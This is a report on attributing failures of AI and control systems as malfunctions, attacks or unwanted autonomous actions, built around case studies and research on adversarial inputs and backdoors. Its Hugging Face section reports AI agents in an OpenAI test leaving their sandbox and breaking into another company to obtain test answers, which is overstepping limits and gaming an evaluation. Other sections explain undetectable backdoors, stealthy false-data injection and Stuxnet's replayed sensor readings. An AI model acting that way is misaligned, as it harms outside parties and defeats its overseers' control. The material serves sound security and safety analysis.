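The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started a program in 2025 to attack American military AI before an opponent does. The program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a standing red team that tests autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises, combining attacks on the models with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and physical tricks. In 2023, the National Academies committee found that most research measured attacks on standard image sets, which are inadequate for simulating combat. SABER addresses that gap, but it cannot solve the problem of hidden triggers, because a red team can try only the attacks it thinks of.

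Congress has mostly addressed the security of military AI through the annual defense authorization acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 ordered a study of the vulnerabilities of military AI. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover threats such as altered models, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers, and require monitoring of systems in use. A separate provision requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for its AI suppliers and write them into its contracts.

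The same act required a team to be set up by June 1, 2026, to oversee the assessment of AI models, and gave it until June 2027, 15 months after the Iran campaign began, to produce a common method. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, as O'Connor recounts. The armed forces were therefore expanding their use of AI well before the deadline for a common method of assessing it.

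Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently evaluates whether autonomous weapons have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered that office's staff cut by about half. The new rules on AI security add to the demand for testing while the office that checks the results has fewer people.

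## Malfunction, attack or unwanted action: what attribution asks

The public argument about the Minab strike mixes three questions: what caused it, who carried it out and who is accountable. The accounts mostly agree on who carried it out but not on the cause, and who is accountable remains open.

The same three questions apply to the night at the fictional water utility. Attribution of cause means deciding whether a failure was a malfunction, an attack or an unwanted autonomous action. Attribution to an actor means deciding who carried out an attack, or whose system acted. Assigning responsibility means deciding who must repair the damage, pay for it, or face discipline or a trial.

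Security specialists often use "attribution" to mean only identifying who was responsible, and even that can mean different things. Katie Nickels, who worked on a catalog of attackers' methods, told E&E News that some people want to identify the person at the keyboard, while others want to link an intrusion to a known group. She was not convinced that a defender needs to know which country was behind an intrusion. The cause of an incident matters more to a defender, because the repair depends on it.

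Not every failure raises all three questions. If the sensor wore out, there is no actor to find, but someone may still have to answer for skipped inspections.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers have a more exact vocabulary for causes. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, combined terms from the study of breakdowns and the study of security. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

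Suppose the sensor in the utility's oldest district broke, which was the fault. The false low pressure in the historian was an error, harmless until something used it. When the AI read it and recommended 11 bar, the AI failed. For the utility as a whole, the AI's failure was a new fault. The utility would have failed too if the pumps had followed the recommendation, but the operator prevented that. Whether "the system failed" that night therefore depends on whether "the system" means the AI or the whole utility.

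The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter because someone has to decide how far back to trace the cause, and people can stop at different points and still be right. A technician who needs a correct reading can stop at the broken sensor. The maintenance manager may go back further and find that a contractor left a seal off, and a court might go back to the director who cut the inspection budget.

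Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, which would give 256 combinations, and they consider 31 of these likely. Three viewpoints apply only to what people do: the person's objective (whether they meant harm), intent (whether they knew what they were doing) and capability (whether they were competent to do it). An engineer can measure the corrosion on a failed sensor, but has to infer a person's objective from other evidence.

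These viewpoints also distinguish deliberate acts from malicious ones. An operator who breaks the rules by silencing an alarm, without realizing the danger, has introduced a deliberate fault but has not attacked anything. According to the paper, a board of inquiry or a court would decide whether a harmful mistake came from incompetence. This makes it hard to separate finding the cause from deciding who is accountable.

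In this vocabulary, an attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. It usually needs a vulnerability, which is a fault inside the system. Most successful attacks so have at least two causes, one of which may be an ordinary defect. The paper compares an intruder who exploits a software flaw to a burst of interference that gets into a device because the device lacks shielding.

### Intentional and unintentional failures of AI

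Machine learning adds failures that were not in the 2004 vocabulary. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint work of Microsoft and Harvard, divides them into intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system for their own ends, and unintentional failures, in which the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

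The first group has 11 entries, including data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial inputs. The second has six, including incomplete testing, distributional shift (the system meets conditions unlike those it was tested in), common corruption (such as noisy or tilted images) and reward hacking (the system satisfies the goal its makers wrote down without doing what they wanted).

Several entries from either group could explain the 11 bar recommendation. Siva Kumar and colleagues count seven of the 11 intentional failures as involving no unauthorized access in the traditional sense, so a clean access log does not rule out an attack on a model.

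The two-way division was useful for the systems of 2019, and Microsoft built it into how its engineers assess threats and how its security staff classify reported flaws. It is less useful for AI agents because it puts every failure without an adversary in one group. A pump model that misreads the weather would be grouped with an agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative.

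### Three categories of cause

Dividing the unintentional group in two gives three categories. A malfunction is a harmful failure that nobody intended, whatever its technical cause. Causes include broken sensors, drift, typing mistakes and untested models. An attack is an act meant to make a system fail, mislead its users or serve someone else. It is still an attack if it fails or has a different effect from the one the attacker wanted. An unwanted autonomous action is a harmful step that an AI agent takes without a person ordering it or an outsider inducing it.

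Suppose the utility discovers that an alarm limit in the old district has changed from 7 bar to 12. If a software bug wrote the wrong number, the change was a malfunction. If the utility's AI assistant raised the limit because it followed instructions in a forged bulletin, the change was an attack. If the operators had asked the assistant to reduce false alarms, and it did so by raising limits until the alarms stopped, the change was an unwanted autonomous action.

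Malfunction and unwanted action are the hardest to tell apart, since nobody intended harm in either case. In a malfunction some part fails to do its job, whereas in an unwanted action an AI agent does what it set out to do, but by a method its owner would have forbidden. An investigator looking for a broken part may not find one, and an outsider harmed by the agent's actions may think they look like the work of a competent intruder. Calling an action unwanted does not imply that the agent wished anyone harm or that it can be held responsible in place of its owner.

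### Examples that cross the categories

Even with these definitions, some failures are difficult to place.

A contractor replaces a pressure gauge in the old district and enters the wrong scale by mistake. For three months the data historian stores twice the true pressure, so mains at 5.5 bar appear as 11. At the next retraining, the model learns that 11 bar is normal there and starts to recommend it.

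A saboteur could have entered the same wrong scale and produced the same records and the same model. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that sets doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 8 percent malicious records in the training data, the dose changed by about 75 percent for half the patients. The researchers chose those records to do damage, and random errors at the same rate would probably do less. But a model learns the same thing from a given record whether someone entered it by mistake or on purpose. Even if the utility can tell from its logs whose account changed the scale, it still doesn't know whether the change was a malfunction or an attack.

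**Jamming that exposes a weakness.** An army's drone sends pictures to a target recognition model on the ground. The opponent jams the radio link, which fills the pictures with noise, and the model labels a bus as a missile launcher when it should have reported that the picture was unusable. The model's makers could have prevented this by training it on noisy pictures, but they never tested it on any.

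The jamming was an attack because the opponent caused it deliberately. The same noise from a worn-out transmitter would have made this a malfunction. Even if the army has located the jammer and knows whose it is, a strike that kills the passengers leaves open who must answer for their deaths. The opponent may only have wanted to blind the drone, the makers skipped an obvious test, and the commander relied on a label from a jammed picture. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, quote a US Defense Department principle that its personnel exercise judgment and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI capabilities". Under that principle, the department's personnel remain responsible despite the jamming, but the principle does not divide responsibility between those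 who built the model and those who used it.

**An attacker who uses a known defect.** A supplier announces a flaw in the software that passes sensor readings to the utility's AI, and releases a patch. The utility puts off installing the patch until spring, when the pumps stop for maintenance. In February, an intruder uses the flaw to feed the AI false readings.

The cause is fairly clearly an attack that succeeded because of a defect. The attacker is harder to identify than if the flaw had been secret, because anyone who read the announcement could then try to exploit it, while few people could have done so before. The utility may never learn who did it, but it can still partly settle who was responsible by asking whether the supplier should have caught the flaw and whether it was reasonable to wait until spring to install the patch, since stopping the pumps in winter has its own risks.

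### Four cases in which the diagnosis changed

In each of the four incidents below, the first explanation was wrong or later evidence cast doubt on it. AI did not cause the first three, which involved ordinary control systems. Engineers can read the programs of such systems, but the causes were still hard to establish.

| Incident | First diagnosis | Later diagnosis | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
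| Triton malware, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Mechanical fault | Attack | About 2 months |
| Oldsmar water plant, Florida, 2021 | Attack from outside | No confirmed intrusion, perhaps an employee's mistake | About 26 months |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Unclear, with early suspicion of a cyberattack | Malfunction with many interacting causes | Nearly 11 months |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Attack by unknown people using AI agents | Unwanted autonomous action by OpenAI's models | 5 days |

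### The Triton malware, 2017

Large chemical plants have safety controllers that are separate from the ordinary control system and shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. In early June 2017, one of these controllers, a Triconex unit made by Schneider Electric, stopped operations at the Petro Rabigh refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week.

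Accounts differ on how they reached that diagnosis. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response to the later shutdown, called the June investigation "insufficient" in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). He said Schneider collected logs, checked the machine and fixed what it took to be a mechanical problem. Schneider replied that the refinery had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. According to the company, cutting the power had cleared the processors' memory, so nobody could have shown that the cause was an intrusion. The company said it found no fault in the components and sent them back.

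Each side has an interest in its own version, but the accounts agree that the investigation's main weakness was that it examined the controller and not the network around it. If Schneider is right, the laboratory had found nothing broken, so there was also little evidence of a mechanical failure.

The attackers stayed in the network and ran their programs several more times. At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again. This time the investigators looked further and found unusual traffic between the office network and the engineers' workstations, and remote logins from one to the other. The refinery's antivirus software had also flagged a well-known tool for stealing passwords. They then found the files of the malware, later named Triton. E&E News reports that at first nobody could rule out an insider. That theory became less likely when investigators found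 a badly configured firewall that had given outsiders a way in.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attack was not fully understood until November, five months after the first shutdown. The laboratory later used public reports to identify 41 observable signs that preceded the August shutdown, and judged 14 of them more likely to be noticed. Someone who already knows there was an attack can recognize such signs much more easily.

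The June diagnosis was partly right, because something had malfunctioned. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while it appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault that set off both emergency shutdowns. The attackers had not wanted a shutdown, and the failure of their own software brought the attack to light.

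Identifying the attacker took much longer than finding the cause. Early suspicion fell on Iran, a rival of Saudi Arabia, because a group linked to the Iranian government had also probed the refinery's networks. In October 2018, more than a year after the second shutdown, the security firm FireEye tied the intrusion to a research institute in Moscow. FireEye had "high confidence" in this link, partly because of an internet address registered to the institute, but said it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware. In March 2022, the Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of the institute, Evgeny Gladkikh. An indictment is only an allegation, so nearly five years after the first shutdown, the courts had still not settled who was responsible.

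### The Oldsmar water plant, 2021

At Oldsmar, a city in Florida whose plant supplied about 15,000 customers, the diagnosis changed in the opposite direction. On February 5, 2021, an employee at the water treatment plant noticed that the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, had jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,000. The employee changed it back at once. About five hours earlier, the same employee had reportedly seen someone log in remotely, but had thought nothing of it because colleagues often did so, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*

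Three days later, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri announced that an intruder had tried to alter the town's water. PBS's *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants* reported that he did not know whether the hacker was in the United States or abroad, and that he did not suspect anyone related to a plant employee. The sheriff thus called the incident an attack before anyone had identified who was responsible, and had apparently set aside the possibility that someone at the plant had done it.

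According to Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, the theory arose when detectives learned that the plant had five computers with remote access for a consultant and assumed that an attacker had used that access (Bay News 9, *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says*, 2023). The remote access was a real weakness, and federal agencies soon issued warnings about it, but it showed only that an intrusion was possible.

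The water industry's center for sharing security information had suggested a simpler explanation early on. An operator trying to raise the setting from 100 to 110 might have typed 110 without deleting the last two zeros of the old figure, which would have produced 11000.

In March 2023, Braithwaite told a conference that the incident had been a "non-event". He said the FBI had investigated for four months and concluded that there had been no attack. Its leading theory, he said, was that the employee who reported the change had caused it by accident. In April, the FBI itself was more cautious, saying it had been "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident.

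An investigation may fail to confirm an intrusion because there was none, or because the plant had not kept the records that would show one. Braithwaite's account is also secondhand, and the affair had embarrassed the city he had managed. Still, no public evidence of an intruder has emerged. A mistake at the keyboard, which would be a malfunction, seems the more likely explanation, but it has not been established. When the FBI made its statement, the sheriff's office said its own case was still open.

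It took about 26 months for the public to hear that the attack was in doubt. If Braithwaite is right about how long the FBI investigated, the investigators had changed their minds by mid-2021. The FBI would not say when it had finished or why it had not made the result public. In the meantime, officials continued to cite Oldsmar as an attack. The head of CISA mentioned it at a congressional hearing in 2022 to support a $1 billion security grant program for states and localities.

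### The Iberian blackout, 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The next day, a judge at Spain's National Court opened a case to determine whether the cause was a cyberattack, which could count as terrorism under Spanish law. Spain's grid operator ruled out an attack, and officials in both countries rejected media reports that a rare atmospheric phenomenon had caused the blackout. Here an attack was a suspicion to investigate, whereas at Oldsmar it had been announced as a conclusion.

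A panel of 49 experts released its final findings on March 20, 2026, nearly 11 months later. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, summarizes them as "a combination of many interacting factors", including oscillations, differences in how parts of the system regulated voltage, and gaps in the control of reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work, and operators use it to raise or lower the voltage.

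Together these factors let the voltage rise quickly. Power plants disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, because high voltage could damage their equipment. If a plant that disconnects was helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further, and the next plant disconnects too. A protective device can therefore work as designed and still contribute to a blackout. Avižienis and colleagues observed that system failures often turn out to come from several coexisting faults, and this case is an extreme example.

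A reconstruction of the order in which voltages rose and plants dropped out settled the matter. A first report, in October 2025, described that sequence but left the root causes to the final report. When the first report appeared, Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

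The panel could explain the blackout without an attack, which gave it a firmer basis for ruling one out than the FBI had at Oldsmar. The investigation reported no evidence of an intruder. Anyone proposing that an intruder disconnected one of the power plants would need some, even though this could have happened in principle and the voltages might have looked much the same. ENTSO-E's members include the operators of the grids that failed, so the association has an interest in the outcome. As a safeguard, experts from two unaffected operators chaired the panel, and regulators sat on it.

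Because so many factors combined to cause the blackout, it is harder to say who is responsible for it. The panel made recommendations on each factor, but any company can blame the factors it did not control.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, announced on July 16, 2026 that it had stopped an intrusion into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole operation. The company could use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the agents had done, but it did not know which model they used or who was running them.

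Hugging Face treated the intrusion as an attack and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know which model was used, but thought someone had either got around the restrictions on a commercial model or used an unrestricted one that anyone can download and run. In both cases, the company assumed that a person wanted to break in. As of July 20, it had not publicly attributed the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

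The next day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents had been running on its models. It had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

On July 17, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's security staff to unexpected behavior by the models, but nobody yet connected this behavior with Hugging Face. On July 20, the staff found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its own investigation showed that the intruder had taken them. It had also found the name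 of an OpenAI server. According to OpenAI, these matches connected the two investigations.

Hugging Face's log was detailed enough to show what had happened, but the company needed OpenAI's records to learn whose system had done it. Identifying the system might have taken far longer if OpenAI had not noticed the activity or had kept quiet about it.

Siva Kumar and colleagues divide failures into intentional and unintentional ones, and this incident would count as unintentional. The closest entry is reward hacking, since the models went after the answers instead of solving the problems. But no part had malfunctioned as a sensor might. The agents took thousands of steps toward a goal, and many of those steps worked. To Hugging Face, they looked like a skilled intruder, and the company had to replace credentials and rebuild machines as it would after any break-in.

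The break-in was an unwanted autonomous action rather than an ordered attack. OpenAI had told the models to exploit software as part of a test, but it says nobody told them to break into another company. There is also no sign that an outsider induced them to do it. This classification depends partly on OpenAI's own description of what the models were trying to do, and the company has an obvious interest in whether the incident is seen as a testing accident or an attack. It asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior.

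Experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said it had not, because "it was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI had intended, and said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Their views are closer than they seem, because Woodward was describing the goal, which people had set, and Hobbhahn was describing the method, which nobody had approved. Neither suggested that the models had developed malicious goals of their own.

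The early mistake about the cause did less harm here than at Petro Rabigh. Hugging Face had closed the entry points and removed the intruder before it knew whose agents were responsible, and those measures were right whether or not a person had ordered the intrusion. The report to law enforcement, however, rested on the presumption that someone had committed a crime.

OpenAI's acknowledgment did not settle who is responsible for the intrusion. Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get as far as it did, which seems to be a criticism of the people running the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But people can be liable for harm they did not intend, and The Record, in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, expected the case to raise questions about liability.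 It was not clear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

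## Why the evidence often fits both an accident and an attack

After the 11 bar recommendation, the fictional utility's engineers have a night of pressure readings, a model file and a list of logins. All of it may fit a worn-out sensor and a break-in equally well. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. Attacks and accidents can exploit the same weakness in a learned model.
2. An attack through ordinary inputs may leave no malicious code.
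3. Opacity, randomness and drift make unexplained errors normal.
4. Attackers can imitate faults.
5. Attacks are rare among anomalies.

Together, these premises imply that a harmful output is weak evidence of what caused it. Some of them apply to more systems than others, and none applies to every system.

### One weakness, two ways to reach it

An attacker and a set of ageing sensors can cause the same mistake in the linear classifier that reads 100 pressures. Its weighted total on this night is −1.0, and it recommends pumping harder once the total passes 0. An attacker who knows the weights can push the total past 0 by changing each reading by slightly more than 0.025 bar, in whichever direction raises the total. Random errors have to be larger to have the same effect, because most of them cancel out. But if the sensors typically err by 0.11 bar, independently of each other, the total passes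 0 in about 1 recommendation in 100, or about once a day if the classifier makes a recommendation every fifteen minutes.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found much the same relationship in image classifiers. For a linear model, the distance d from an image to the nearest input that the model gets wrong is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

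Here σ is the typical size of the random noise added to each value in the image, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left, which is −2.33 when μ is 1 percent. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1 percent, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A small color image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away from the original. An attacker who can choose the direction of the change can therefore cause an error with a change less than one-twentieth the size of the typical noise.

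Neural networks are not linear, but the distances Ford and colleagues measured were close to those this formula gives. They conclude that adversarial inputs and mistakes under noise come from the same set of errors, and that an attacker looks for the nearest error.

Accidents can also produce errors that look like sabotage. One image recognition model classified 57 percent of very noisy images correctly, but saving the images in an ordinary compressed format reduced that to 10 percent. People can hardly see the difference, yet the model changed its label for one picture from "space shuttle" to "submarine". If a software update changed how an army's drones compress their pictures, the army's target recognition model could start making similar mistakes without an attack.

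The overlap, however, is only partial. Training on adversarial inputs made one model better at handling noise but worse at handling extreme changes of contrast, where it was 55 percent accurate, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary version. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found a clearer difference between the two kinds of error. They trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn curves to recognize which ones cross themselves. Because they had generated the curves, they could calculate how close each one was to the true dividing line between the two classes.

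About 53 percent of the network's ordinary mistakes were on curves very close to that line, although only 6 percent of all curves were that close. These were hard cases that people might also get wrong. Attacks that altered individual pixels cut accuracy from 98.75 to 12.86 percent and worked on both easy and hard curves. For a network like this one, a blatant mistake on an easy input is therefore some evidence of an attack.

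That clue became weaker when Kindermans and Staats made the network more robust by training it on noisy images. Attacks caused about 90 percent fewer errors, but the remaining errors were mostly on hard cases, as are errors made without an attack. A utility that hardens its model this way should suffer fewer successful attacks, but those that succeed may be harder to recognize.

Researchers still disagree about why these weaknesses exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace them to patterns that predict well but are brittle. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that this explains only some adversarial inputs, and that others exploit blind spots in a particular trained model. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed another mechanism and noted that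 there was still no consensus.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) suggests, on geometric grounds, that the weaknesses are very widespread. The paper examines the set of all images that a network confidently labels "cat". In small images with 3,072 values, this set had about 3,060 dimensions, while natural photographs of a given kind of object vary in only about 20. A set that large fills almost the whole space, so nearly any image is close to it. Even the most robust of the 18 networks compared had this problem. If the utility's engineers find such a weak spot in the pump model, it is therefore not a sign of tampering.

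A reliable detector of altered inputs would avoid the problem. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for changes up to a certain size can be used to build a classifier that resists changes half that size, although the classifier would be too slow for practical use. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built, so those claims were probably too optimistic.

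### False readings that agree with each other

The investigators at the Petro Rabigh refinery could identify an attack partly because they found the Triton files. But an attacker who feeds false readings to the pump model does not have to change its program or parameters, so an engineer who compares the model's file with the supplier's original finds no difference.

False readings may reveal an attack if they conflict with other readings. Suppose the old district has three pressure sensors at the same point, all reading 50 meters of head, the height to which the pressure could lift water (50 meters is roughly 5 bar). If one sensor changes to 55 while the others stay at 50, the mismatch shows that something is wrong. If all three change to 55, there is no mismatch, and the readings are the same whether an attacker changed them or a contractor calibrated all three sensors against the same faulty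 gauge.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked out when false readings escape notice in a whole network. A grid's control center cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it calculates the state of the grid from many meters. In the simplified linear model they studied, the relationship is

z = Hx + e

The list z contains all the meter readings, and x contains the quantities the control center wants to know, such as the voltage angles that determine how power flows. H is a table of numbers, derived from the layout and electrical properties of the lines, that converts any state x into the readings it should produce. The list e contains the meters' small random errors.

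The control center finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates what the meters should have read if x̂ were correct. The gap between actual and predicted readings, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its overall size exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

Now an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. The attack escapes this check if

a = Hc

where c is any list of errors that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimate. The reason is simple. Adding Hc to the readings moves the best estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c, which moves the predicted readings by Hc as well. Actual and predicted readings change by the same amount, so the residual stays as it was.

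In the example of the three water sensors, each sensor directly measures the one unknown pressure, so H is a column of three ones. If the attacker adds 5 to one reading, the best estimate becomes 51.7 and the residuals are 3.3, −1.7 and −1.7. If the attacker adds 5 to all three readings, a equals H × 5, so the estimate becomes 55 and every residual is zero.

Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct such an attack, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns. For the water sensors, this means more than two, so all three. An attack on a large grid may require a much smaller share of the meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to put a chosen error into one quantity usually needed to control only 10.

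The attacker also has to know H, which companies normally keep inside their control centers and which changes whenever the operator takes a line out for maintenance. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced staff may notice a problem that the software doesn't detect.

Whether a hidden error also looks like an accident depends on the system. Three sensors of the same make, calibrated by the same person, can easily share an error. Ten meters at different substations are much less likely to go wrong by exactly the amounts that cancel out in the residual. Such a pattern would be strong evidence of an attack, but an engineer could discover it only with a measurement that the attacker did not control, such as a technician's reading from a separate gauge.

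The premise about malicious code is therefore true of the AI but not necessarily of the rest of the plant. Someone had to reach the sensors, the lines or the historian to change the readings, which may have required malware on another computer or only a valid password.

### Errors that nobody can explain

If engineers cannot explain a conventional controller's behavior from its program, they have good reason to suspect tampering. Unexplained behavior in a neural network is weaker evidence of tampering, because engineers often cannot explain the network's correct outputs either.

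Language models are also difficult to investigate because their answers can vary randomly. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a certain question in 2 percent of runs. An investigator who repeats the question 50 times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing that answer, so failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that someone altered the original question or documents. Most predictive models, including the fictional pump model, return the same output for the same input. If the utility had kept the exact input from 2:50 a.m., its engineers could run the model again and learn whether that input leads to 11 bar. They still would not know who or what had produced the input.

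Drift also causes errors without any attack, and those errors change over time. After a large employer leaves town, a demand model may be wrong every weekday until it is retrained, and an attacker's interference could be mistaken for the same error. But drift usually builds up over days or weeks, so it would be an unlikely cause of a jump to 11 bar on one night, unless something such as a large fire had suddenly changed the town's water use.

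So the premise is strongest for language models and large neural networks. It hardly applies to a controller built on explicit equations, like the one for the Danish town of Randers.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Engineers cannot always rule out a backdoor, even by examining the model file thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this by analyzing what a dishonest outside company could hide in a model that a customer, like the fictional utility, pays it to train. The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Other tests soon take impossibly long as the problem grows.

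Their first result shows that a backdoor can be hidden in any model, but only from testers who just submit inputs and look at the outputs. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The dishonest trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To use the backdoor, the trainer slightly changes an input so that some of its digits form a valid signature of the rest. The check then overrides the model's output. Without the key, a tester has no feasible way to find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. An expert who reads the model's internals might still notice the added check, because this construction does not disguise it.

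The second result covers testers who have everything, including the model's parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, where the first set of parameters is random and training adjusts only the last. The trainer runs the correct procedure on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. Goldwasser and colleagues show that telling these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. They prove a similar result for a second type of simple network under a different assumption.

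If the assumptions hold, no efficient procedure can examine any finished model from an untrusted trainer and certify that it has no backdoor. The same limit applies to certifying that a model resists adversarial inputs, because a tampered model can look exactly like a robust one even though any input can be changed slightly to make the model fail. Even if the utility inspected its model and found nothing, a sufficiently skilled supplier could still have planted a backdoor.

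The theorem has limits that help defenders. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept, because developers normally train all of a network's layers afterward, and nobody had shown that the rigged randomness would survive this. A customer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of each input. This works if the trigger changes the input by less than the noise does, but a trainer who knows about the noise can choose a larger trigger.

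Another weakness of the hidden backdoor in the simple network is that the trainer activates it by adding the same secret list of numbers to any input. Someone who has both a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to recover the list. After an incident, a stored copy of the input could therefore help an investigator find a backdoor that inspections of the model had missed.

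Recent work is more encouraging about backdoors from poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognize the trigger from those examples, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. If the trigger is too complicated for anyone to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. A secret key therefore does not help such an attacker plant a trigger that the defender cannot learn to recognize.

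Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret trigger, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger both rose with the number of examples. With a trigger based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. For one family of moderately complex triggers, an existing method that searches a model for its trigger supplied labels good enough for reconstruction, though it needed more examples.

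The two papers are consistent because the trainer in the earlier one manipulates the parameters or the random numbers and does not depend on labels. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing a trigger, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. To reconstruct the trigger, the defender needs representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. The utility has only one suspicious night and doesn't know whether that night's input set off a backdoor.

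### Stuxnet and the imitation of faults

An attacker who controls equipment can make it behave as if it were breaking down, or set off several faults in a row. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) warns that operators who confuse attacks with faults may apply the wrong remedy. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) notes that faults follow the laws of physics, while an attacker's interference need not look like physical wear, which could help operators tell them apart. A bearing that goes from perfect to ruined and back within an hour is suspicious, but an attacker who knows the plant can choose damage that looks natural.

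The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium needed for fuel or weapons. The plant's controllers ran conventional software without machine learning. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two separate attacks from Stuxnet's code.

The earlier attack targeted the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. The malware placed itself between the controllers' legitimate program and the sensors and valves. When certain conditions occurred in the plant, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop. The program and the operators' screens received the recording while the malware closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. The security firm Symantec also describes the replay, and adds that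 the code stopped operators from changing the valves during the attack.

The plant had additional pressure controllers that should have opened exhaust valves. Langner thinks the malware probably changed the calibration of their sensors, so that any pressure registered as normal. If so, the attackers deliberately caused the same kind of calibration error that the three water sensors shared.

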